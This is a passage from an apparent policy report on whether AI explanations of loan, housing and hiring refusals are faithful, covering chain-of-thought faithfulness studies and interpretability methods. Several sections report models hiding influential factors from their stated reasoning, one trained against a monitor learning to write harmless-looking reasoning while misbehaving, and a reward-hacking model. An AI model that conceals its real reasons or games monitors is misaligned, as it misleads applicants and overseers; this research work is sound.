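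### Explaining a decision made by rules

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars it from public housing. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, generated an explanation that correctly stated that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But as in the two-fault example, if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

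Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would get the same request approved. If a student applies for one kind of grant, an explanation doesn't qualify just because it shows she could have had another kind. The standard is lenient in that the explanation need not say which change would work.

Let $C$ be the facts that the explanation cites and that the person could change without asking for something else. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the reasons for the refusal, each a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal of that request. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when $C$ includes at least one fact from every reason:

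$$C \cap R_j \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k$$

For the family, $R_1$ contains only the assets and $R_2$ contains only the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets includes nothing from $R_2$. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason.

Arunkumar tested this on seven rule systems. Three cover eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to software, such as who may edit a shared document. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons, no single reason was enough. The exception was a set of rules for a code-sharing site, where the reasons shared a fact about the person's role.

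The study used 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons, and scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models. The usual check on such explanations is whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar tested whether this check also identifies recourse-valid explanations by calculating how often it would rank a valid explanation above an invalid one, where 50% is chance. The check scored 93% for small models explaining refusals with one reason, but 49% for all 20 models explaining refusals with several. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37% would have left the person refused.

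Language models were useful as judges only when asked the right question. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the valid ones. Arunkumar also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. GPT-6 Luna scored 97% on that question and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67%. A deployer would therefore have to compare a judge with exact answers before using it.

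The table shows the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid. The small models have between 8 and 21 billion parameters. "Reasoning on" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Independent reasons for the refusal | Small models | Small models asked for every rule | Four open models, reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
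| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Across all refusals with several reasons, small models ranged from 23% to 70% and frontier models from 92% to 99%. Turning reasoning on raised four open-weight models from a range of 40–77% to 89–99%. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort. On the hardest refusals, more effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

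Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the refusal, improved results by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had much room to improve. Asking the model to tell the person what to change did not help. But in the longer explanations, the small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant.

Refusals with four or more reasons required 4.5 changes on average. A letter that gave no more than four reasons, as the commentary on Regulation B suggests, could therefore be entirely true and still not tell the applicant everything they would need to change to succeed.

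Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, did much worse when it saw the decision but not the rules, as happens when a deployer asks a model to explain the output of another company's system. Its score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Without the rules, small models' scores changed by anything from a 19-point fall to a 29-point rise, but all of them gave true reasons less often. When Arunkumar instead calculated the reasons and put them in the prompt, three small models averaged 95%. An agency that owns its rules should therefore calculate the reasons itself and use the model only to put them into words.

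Even a recourse-valid explanation may contain bad advice. Arunkumar used three small models to generate explanations of exactly what applicants should change, then ran the rules on the altered applications. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. Some applicants cannot succeed whatever they change, for example because of a lifetime ban. When Arunkumar treated such facts as fixed, no change could reverse 86% of the public-housing refusals that had several reasons. The study did not measure whether models' explanations include the fact that no change would help, which may be the most useful thing for these applicants to know.

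These percentages do not show how often real applicants get bad explanations, because Arunkumar simplified the rules and sampled evenly from possible combinations of facts, not from actual applications. A language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation, although its verdicts matched a human's in 95% of a sample of 200. No applicants took part, so the study cannot show what people would do with the letters.

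### Testing a model's account of its own decision

When the model itself made the decision, there are no rules to run to check its explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no definitive measure of faithfulness exists when the model's true reasoning is unknown, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The most common is to change one input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention that input.

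Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the order of the options.

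In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. It added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

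In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found a much wider range. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hints that had influenced it 39.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted the result better than its size did. But three ways of scoring the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

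Applicants normally see a model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second study of the same models, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in none of its 819 answers but in 93% of its reasoning. Some of the keywords Young searched for, such as "source" or "pattern", could appear without any reference to the hint, so the study may overstate how often the reasoning referred to it. Even so, a bank that keeps only the final answer will often discard the best evidence of what influenced that answer.

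These tests put the hint in the question, whereas a model deciding on a loan reads a file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, in a setting closer to that one. Each model received information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and a request for advice on a related question. The information appeared either in the user's message or in material retrieved by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preferences.

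When an answer followed the user's preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to do so if the preference came from retrieved material or the model had to infer it. For retrieved material, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Catering to a user differs from judging an applicant, but if the pattern carries over, self-explanations will be least reliable when the model has pieced together the decisive fact from several documents, which is when a lender most needs them.

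*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to a good argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument could then settle the answer. The objection is fair for exam questions but weaker when the input is an applicant's religion, because she needs to know that the answer would have changed without it, however good the argument that followed.

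### Loans and jobs

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran the test on seven models from 2025 that screened job, loan and university applicants. A language model read a few files from each set and proposed features that might affect the decision. The researchers then made two versions of many files, one with the feature and one without, and looked for features that shifted the decisions but that the models rarely cited as a justification in their written reasoning.

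Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the ratio of debt to income was a decisive problem in the refused application, but good credit outweighed the same ratio in the approved one. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the sentence changed the decision, religion was cited in the reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

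The other hidden effects were similar in size, about 1.5 to 6 points. Two Gemma models favoured applicants who were proficient in English or wrote formally. Every hidden effect of sex favoured women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the neighbourhood in mortgage applications, so a lender cannot assume it knows which groups its own model favours.

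An average shift of 3.7 points means that the sentence about religion decided the outcome for at least one applicant in 27. A letter citing only debts would mislead those applicants but could be accurate for others, so the average cannot show whether a particular letter is true.

The method can find only features that a person or system has proposed. It would also miss cases in which a model called ethnicity irrelevant but was still influenced by it, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted such remarks as disclosing the factor. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

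### What self-explanations get right

The best case for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, one model judged a person from a short profile, such as whether she earned more than $50,000 a year. Another model saw the profile and the answer, and predicted what the first would say about a real person who differed in at most two facts. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

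$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, but an outsider could supply much of it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced these explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost even less. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit thus came from what any capable model would guess. The small remainder suggests that models have some access to their own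 reasons.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. On the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. This is mildly reassuring, but an average over short profiles would not reveal a problem that affects a few applicants.

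A deployer can check one kind of self-explanation by asking the model what change would have reversed its decision, then running it on the changed file. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores models on whether the proposed change reverses the decision and whether it is as small as possible. According to Arunkumar's review of this research, the proposed changes often fail to reverse the decision or are far larger than necessary, though less so for larger models. A bank could discard the changes that fail before it writes to the applicant. The remaining explanations would be true, but they could still omit other factors in the decision.

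The timing of the bank's request also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary from run to run, as its answers can, and that asking for an explanation can make its predictions worse. If the bank asks only after the decision, the model composes an account from the file and the result, much as another model could. A court may also reject reasons that an authority composes after the fact. If the bank asks for the reasons together with the decision, it avoids that problem, but the request may change the decision.

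### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike a later explanation, written reasoning could have contributed to the answer, because the model produces it first and then takes it as input while generating the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that for the reasoning to be faithful, its steps must also make a difference to the answer and include every factor that was important.

Researchers can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer by deleting or altering that step. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers had removed the step stating that 12 times 12 is 144. A bank could remove "her debts are too high" from the reasoning and see whether the model still refuses. But the result would be hard to interpret. If the model still refused, the debts might have played no part, or the debts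 and a short credit history might each have been enough for a refusal. If the answer changed, the cause might be that the edited text looked unlike anything the model would write.

A model's written steps are more likely to affect its answer when the problem is too hard to solve without them. A model that cannot do a long calculation at once has to use its intermediate results. A yes-or-no decision on a loan may not require such steps, so the model could decide on a refusal early and fill in the reasons afterwards. Written reasoning would then be a poor guide to how the model makes lending decisions, though it might be more reliable for an asylum claim with conflicting documents.

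A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence against the deployer. If it lists the applicant's neighbourhood as a ground for refusal, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the neighbourhood affected the decision, and knows what to test. If it lists only debts and income, the investigator learns very little, because in all these experiments models left out factors that had changed their answers.

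Training can make a model's stated reasons even less reliable. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. A lender that trained its model never to mention neighbourhoods could likewise hide the evidence that neighbourhoods still influence its decisions.

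Lenders also cannot look up how faithful a model is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. These tests would not replace one on the lender's own applications, because faithfulness varies so much with the kind of input.

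### Whether some groups get worse explanations

A model could treat two groups equally in its decisions and still give one group vaguer reasons, which would make it harder for those people to find errors or object. Agarwal and colleagues saw a related difference when one model gave more reasons for refusing applications from minority neighbourhoods.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 80 scenarios in hiring, credit, medicine and law. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in what they indicated about the person's group, mostly through the name. Veldanda reports statistically significant differences between the explanations on every measure. The differences were small for length, medium for tone, and large for reading level and for how cautiously the explanation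 was worded. But the main result compares the size of these differences with zero, and two explanations would probably differ somewhat even if both names came from the same group. Without a same-group comparison, the result does not show that group membership caused the differences.

The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative, but they are mixed. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and gave slightly more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave about one and a half fewer reasons than those for Christians, but this result comes from only 40 pairs. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. With 25 such comparisons, about one would look significant by chance.

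The extreme cases are a more practical concern. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda tried instructing two models to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equal detail, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length. A lender could prevent such gaps more simply by fixing what every letter must contain and rejecting drafts that leave something out.

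### The comparison with human officials

People also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's manner may notice every weakness in her file and sincerely cite her debts as the reason for refusing her a loan. Barez and colleagues see a parallel with language models, since in both cases a simple verbal account has to represent a more complicated process. A defender of language models can therefore argue that the law has always accepted imperfect accounts from officials and should not demand more from a machine.

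This argument fails for credit decisions because Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons whether an officer or a model made the decision. If officers often give false reasons, their banks are breaking the rule too, and that does not excuse other lenders from following it.

The argument is stronger for public authorities, because courts mostly review the reasons an official gives and rarely ask what went on in her mind. But they do this because the legislature gave her the power to decide. By signing the reasons, she adopts them as the grounds for the decision and can be held accountable for them. She may also have to treat the next applicant consistently. None of this applies to a model's explanation until an official considers the case and adopts the reasons as her own.

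A hidden factor in a model also affects more people than one officer's hidden prejudice, because it applies to everyone the model assesses, possibly at several lenders that rent the same model. An applicant whom a different officer might have approved may get the same refusal from all of those lenders.

Models are easier to test than officers in one way. A bank can run the same file through a model it controls a hundred times, changing only the name, with no memory carried over between runs. An officer would remember the file. Such tests could give the bank better evidence for its reasons than it ever had for its officers' reasons. If it could have run them but instead sent out whatever reasons the model wrote, it has less excuse than an officer who misjudged her own motives.

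## Finding reasons inside a language model

Testing a language model from the outside can show that a fact changed its decision, but only if someone thought to test that fact. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's outputs from the computations inside it, might reveal factors nobody suspected. Researchers might also use it to test whether a decision depended on a fact that the model pieced together from several documents, since they can't simply delete such a fact from the file.

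Suppose a property company uses an open-weight model to screen tenants. The model reads a woman's application form, bank statements and a letter from her last landlord, and rejects her application. The written reason it generates is that the rent is too high for her income. But her bank statements show payments to a nursery, and the company's lawyer worries that the model inferred she has a young child. United States housing law generally bars landlords from rejecting people because they have children.

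### From numbers to a reason

The model splits the file into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. It then updates these lists in dozens of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and another component processes the information at each token. Researchers call the resulting numbers activations. The last token's final activations determine the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse".

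To find a reason for the refusal, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Run the file through the model again and record the activations.
2. Break them into features, which are patterns a person can name, such as "late payment" or "young child".
3. Trace which features made "refuse" more likely.
4. Suppress or replace those features and see whether the model still refuses.

Anyone with the model's parameters can do the first step in a single run. The second step is difficult because a single neuron, a basic computing unit of the model, usually responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons. A researcher who skips the last step may show that the model represented the child, but not that this representation affected the decision.

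### Probes

A probe measures one property the researcher chose in advance. To build a simple one, the researcher runs many files through the model from applicants with young children and many from applicants without, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction in activation space. The further the woman's activations lie along it, the more strongly the model represents her as having a young child.

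The researcher can also use the direction to edit the activations:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $h \cdot u$ is the probe's reading, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If the groups average 5 and 1, $b$ is 3, so the edit changes the woman's reading from 4 to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researcher then checks whether the model still refuses her.

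In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used such edits on models that screened job applicants. They gave the models real résumés with names that signalled race and sex, and instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests. When the researchers added details about a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

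Karvonen and Marks then edited the race and sex directions in four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. They had derived the directions from short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on résumés in which only membership of a college alumni group hinted at race. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

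They used the edit to make decisions fairer, but the property company could apply it to one file to help explain a decision. If the model then approved the woman, the company would have good evidence that the child had affected the original decision. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the direction might also carry related information, such as high monthly spending, which a landlord has better grounds to consider. The company would have to check that the edit didn't change how the model represented her spending.

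An unchanged refusal would prove less, because the model might represent the child in a way that a single direction does not capture. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, who removed only about half of the racial bias from two smaller models and found that their edit worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. A probe for children also cannot show whether the model refused the woman because of her accent, her religion or her postcode.

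### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because nobody chooses the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding a few features from a very long list. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. On the woman's file, the active features might include "arrears", "nursery" and "single income", so the company could find the nursery payments without already suspecting them.

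Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Circuit Tracing* that people's descriptions of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features activate. A feature that researchers call "young child" might also respond to teachers or toys.

The list can also lack the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. This training gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. The property company might find features for "nursery" and "part-time work" but not for "probably a mother".

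A list of active features also doesn't show which ones led to the refusal. Researchers can suppress features to see how they affect one another, but *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods of this kind as needing a prohibitive amount of computation because there are so many features. The paper's alternative estimates the connections statistically. On benchmark data, it was about as accurate as the leading methods and used a fraction of the computation. A statistical connection would be weaker evidence of a reason than the result of an actual edit, but it could help a company decide which edits to try.

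### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps between a prompt and a model's output. Researchers first train a replacement model, which substitutes features that people can name for the original model's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

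In their introductory example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". Because a graph describes the replacement model, not the original, Lindsey and colleagues then edited the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

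A graph of the model's decision to refuse the woman might show one route from the nursery payments through "young child" to "refuse", and another from the rent through "too expensive" to "refuse". The company could suppress "young child" and see whether the model approved her. It could also suppress both routes, in case either one alone was enough for a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful examples they chose to publish, the graphs captured just a small fraction of what the model was doing.

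Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest replacement for Haiku reconstructed the original's activations with an average error of 21.7%. For a much smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To make a graph match the original's output, researchers add what is missing as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In one representative graph of the small model, features accounted for 80% of the most important inputs, or 61% on a stricter measure that scores complete explanations higher.

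The original method also did not explain attention, so its graphs showed that information had moved between tokens but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku chose option B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of the woman's refusal could similarly show that a complaint from her last landlord contributed to the decision, but not why it outweighed a good reference. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of attention to the graphs.

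The size of the graphs is another obstacle. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, and tens of thousands may remain after researchers remove the weak ones. A rental file is much longer, with thousands of words. The decision is a single word, which helps because each graph explains one token. But if the model writes two pages of reasoning before it answers, researchers may have to trace many tokens to find where it settled on a refusal.

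### Translating activations into words

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in ordinary prose. Each autoencoder starts as two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

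One of their cases closely resembles the worry about the nursery payments. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one message that mentioned vodka, the translated activations suggested that the model already represented the user as a native Russian speaker before it reached that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They eventually traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

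In another case, the researchers explained a single wrong report. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. A landlord could combine the same methods to check whether a model had ignored the affordability calculator it was supposed to use.

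However, the translations often contain false claims about the text given to the model, and more training did not reduce this. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can catch an invented bank payment by checking the file, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The translating model can also draw its own conclusions, so "probably has a young child" might be its guess rather than something the screening model represented.

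Researchers can test a translation by editing its text, converting both versions back into activations, and adding the difference between them to the original model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time.

Some related systems answer questions about activations, so a lawyer could ask one, "Did the model think she had a child?" But rewording a question shifted these systems' scores by up to 10%, and a leading question can prompt a plausible guess. An unprompted mention of the child would therefore be better evidence than a yes to the lawyer's question.

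These methods may also miss activity that a model cannot put into words. In July 2026 Anthropic published another technique, the J-lens, which grew out of research on a subset of Claude's internal computations (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*). The summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. If a bias against parents operates in the automatic part, a method that reads only the reportable part could miss it.

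### Cost and access

| Method | Preparation | Work for each decision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples for each property | One run to read it, another to test an edit | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training on a large set of activations | One run, then interpreting the active features | Activations |
| Attribution graph | Training a replacement for much of the model | A graph for each token studied, an expert to read it, and edits to confirm it | Parameters and activations |
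| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | About 500 tokens of text for each activation, then checks by other methods | Parameters for training, activations for use |

For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A large landlord could afford that and could use the trained autoencoder for every later decision by the same model. Using it to read a whole file would be harder to justify, because at 500 tokens of explanation per activation, a 3,000-token file would produce 1.5 million tokens. The landlord would have to choose which parts to read.

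### How close these methods are to giving legal reasons

The case for optimism starts with the law, which requires only a few true reasons for a single decision, such as refusing a tenant, and not an account of everything in the model. Researchers can already propose reasons that nobody suspected and test them by editing the model. They have also confirmed some explanations of single outputs with a second method. Probes need little enough compute for routine use.

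The methods also work on much larger models than they did a few years ago, and Anthropic uses them to investigate real incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that these investigations often depend on finding which factors in the context drove a model's decisions. A tenant whose application was refused wants to know the same thing. Lindsey adds that the need for these methods is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

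However, a company must explain its decision to every tenant it refuses, including those with long, untidy files, and not only in the quarter of cases that researchers understand. The published successes also mostly concern rhymes, capital cities, sums and safety tests, which are much simpler than weighing a tenant's income against her references.

Simpler methods may also work better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at controlling a model. Controlling a model is different from explaining it, but a company should at least check whether it could learn as much by deleting the nursery payments from the file as by using a probe. Orgad and colleagues also point out that findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" mean nothing to most people who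 have to act on them.

Colorado's draft rules would require landlords to give the principal reasons, but ranking reasons requires knowing how large the missing ones might be. A graph might attribute 35% of the push towards "refuse" to the woman's income, 25% to arrears and 20% to many small features, and leave 20% unexplained. If everything pushes in the same direction, nothing in the unexplained part can outweigh income or arrears, so the company can safely name both. If income and arrears account for only 12% and 10%, the unexplained part could contain the main reason. Real effects can also cancel out, so a small unexplained total may hide two large factors that push in opposite directions.

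The same gap matters even more for discrimination, because having a young child could account for only 5% of the push toward a decision and still tip a borderline case. But a lawyer who already suspects this needs only a reliable "young child" direction and a way to edit it without changing anything else, not the full ranking of factors. The methods therefore seem much closer to being able to test whether one named factor mattered than to being able to list the main factors in a decision.

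### Whether complete explanation is the right goal

The two best-known research teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible, and argue that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses.

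This suits the law fairly well, since the EU's Court of Justice does not require a description of every step. But an incomplete explanation is a bigger problem for a tenant who has been refused than for a research team. An engineer can fix one cause of a fault and then look for the next, while a company that has found one cause of a refusal may send the tenant a letter that omits a more important one.

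In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) reject the search for reasons inside the model on more basic grounds. They argue that researchers build simplified substitutes for the model, using concepts that may be the researchers' own and not the model's. They think people need a small set of stable factors that they can change and check.

In one example, a clinic uses a points rule to decide which patients with chest pain to refer urgently. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised blood marker adds 1, age over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart deducts 1. A patient needs 2 points to be referred urgently. A positive blood test raises one patient's total from 1.5 to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. When staff ask a chatbot whether a normal blood test would change its advice, it replies that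 this depends on the overall picture.

Pafla and colleagues are right that the points rule would serve the patient better. Their objection to borrowed concepts is also fair, but editing the model partly addresses it. If suppressing the concept a researcher labels "young child" changes the decision in many files where a child is the only relevant difference, the label is accurate enough for a lawyer's purpose, even if the model's concept does not exactly match the human one. And a tenant who could change only the listed factors would never discover an unlisted one. Internal methods are more useful to whoever investigates the company than to the person reading its letter.

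### Models that deployers rent

The property company could do all this because it ran an open-weight model. A company that rents a frontier model normally gets its text output but not its activations. For the same reason, Karvonen and Marks measured bias in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but tested their edit only on open models.

Free tools make it easier to look for reasons inside open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for several such models. Neither helps a company whose decisions come from a closed model. The company could study an open model that gives similar answers, but two models can reject the same tenant for different reasons.

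The developer would therefore have to supply the explanation, which the law obliges it to do only in limited circumstances. It could do this without handing over its parameters. A landlord could submit a disputed file for the developer to rerun. The developer could then read a standard set of probes for characteristics such as race, disability and having children, edit each one, and report whether the decision changed. It could spread the cost of building the probes over all its customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study the question closely, but their autoencoders seemed to transfer well between versions of a model with different further training, so a developer might not need a new one for every customised version.

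A developer that reran a model to explain a decision would have to make sure the rerun matched the original. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 gave the answers its instructions said would earn a reward, but they could not reproduce this behavior through Anthropic's public service because it depended on small technical settings. If a developer reran a tenant's rejected application under laboratory settings, it might explain an answer the landlord never received. The developer would need to store the exact model version and settings, or record the relevant activations when the model made the decision.

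The landlord would also have to trust the developer, which has a reason to protect its product. If the developer reported that the young child had caused the refusal, the landlord could check by removing the nursery payments and running the file again. A report that no protected characteristic had mattered would be much harder to check, because the landlord would not know which probes the developer had tried, how well they worked or how much of the decision they left unexplained.

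## Testing an explanation against the legal standard

A landlord checking a developer's claim that no protected characteristic affected a decision needs tests that an outsider can repeat, as does a court or regulator checking a bank's explanation of a refusal. They have little reason to take the company's word. The laws use terms such as "accurately describe", "principal" and "specific" but provide no way to measure them, so someone has to decide what test result would show that an explanation fails.

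Suppose a bank's model estimates a woman's risk of default at 40%, and the bank's limit is 25%. The bank refuses her a loan, citing her short credit history and high card balances.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

The EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that "accurately describe" the factors considered. Both call for a faithful explanation. The bank can test its letter by changing the facts it cited and running the model again. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common measures:

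$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

- $s(x)$ is the model's estimate of the risk for the applicant's file $x$.
- $R$ is the set of facts that the letter gives as reasons.
- $x^{\setminus R}$ is her file with those facts replaced, for example by the values of someone who narrowly passed.
- $x^{R}$ keeps her values for those facts and takes everything else from the person who passed.

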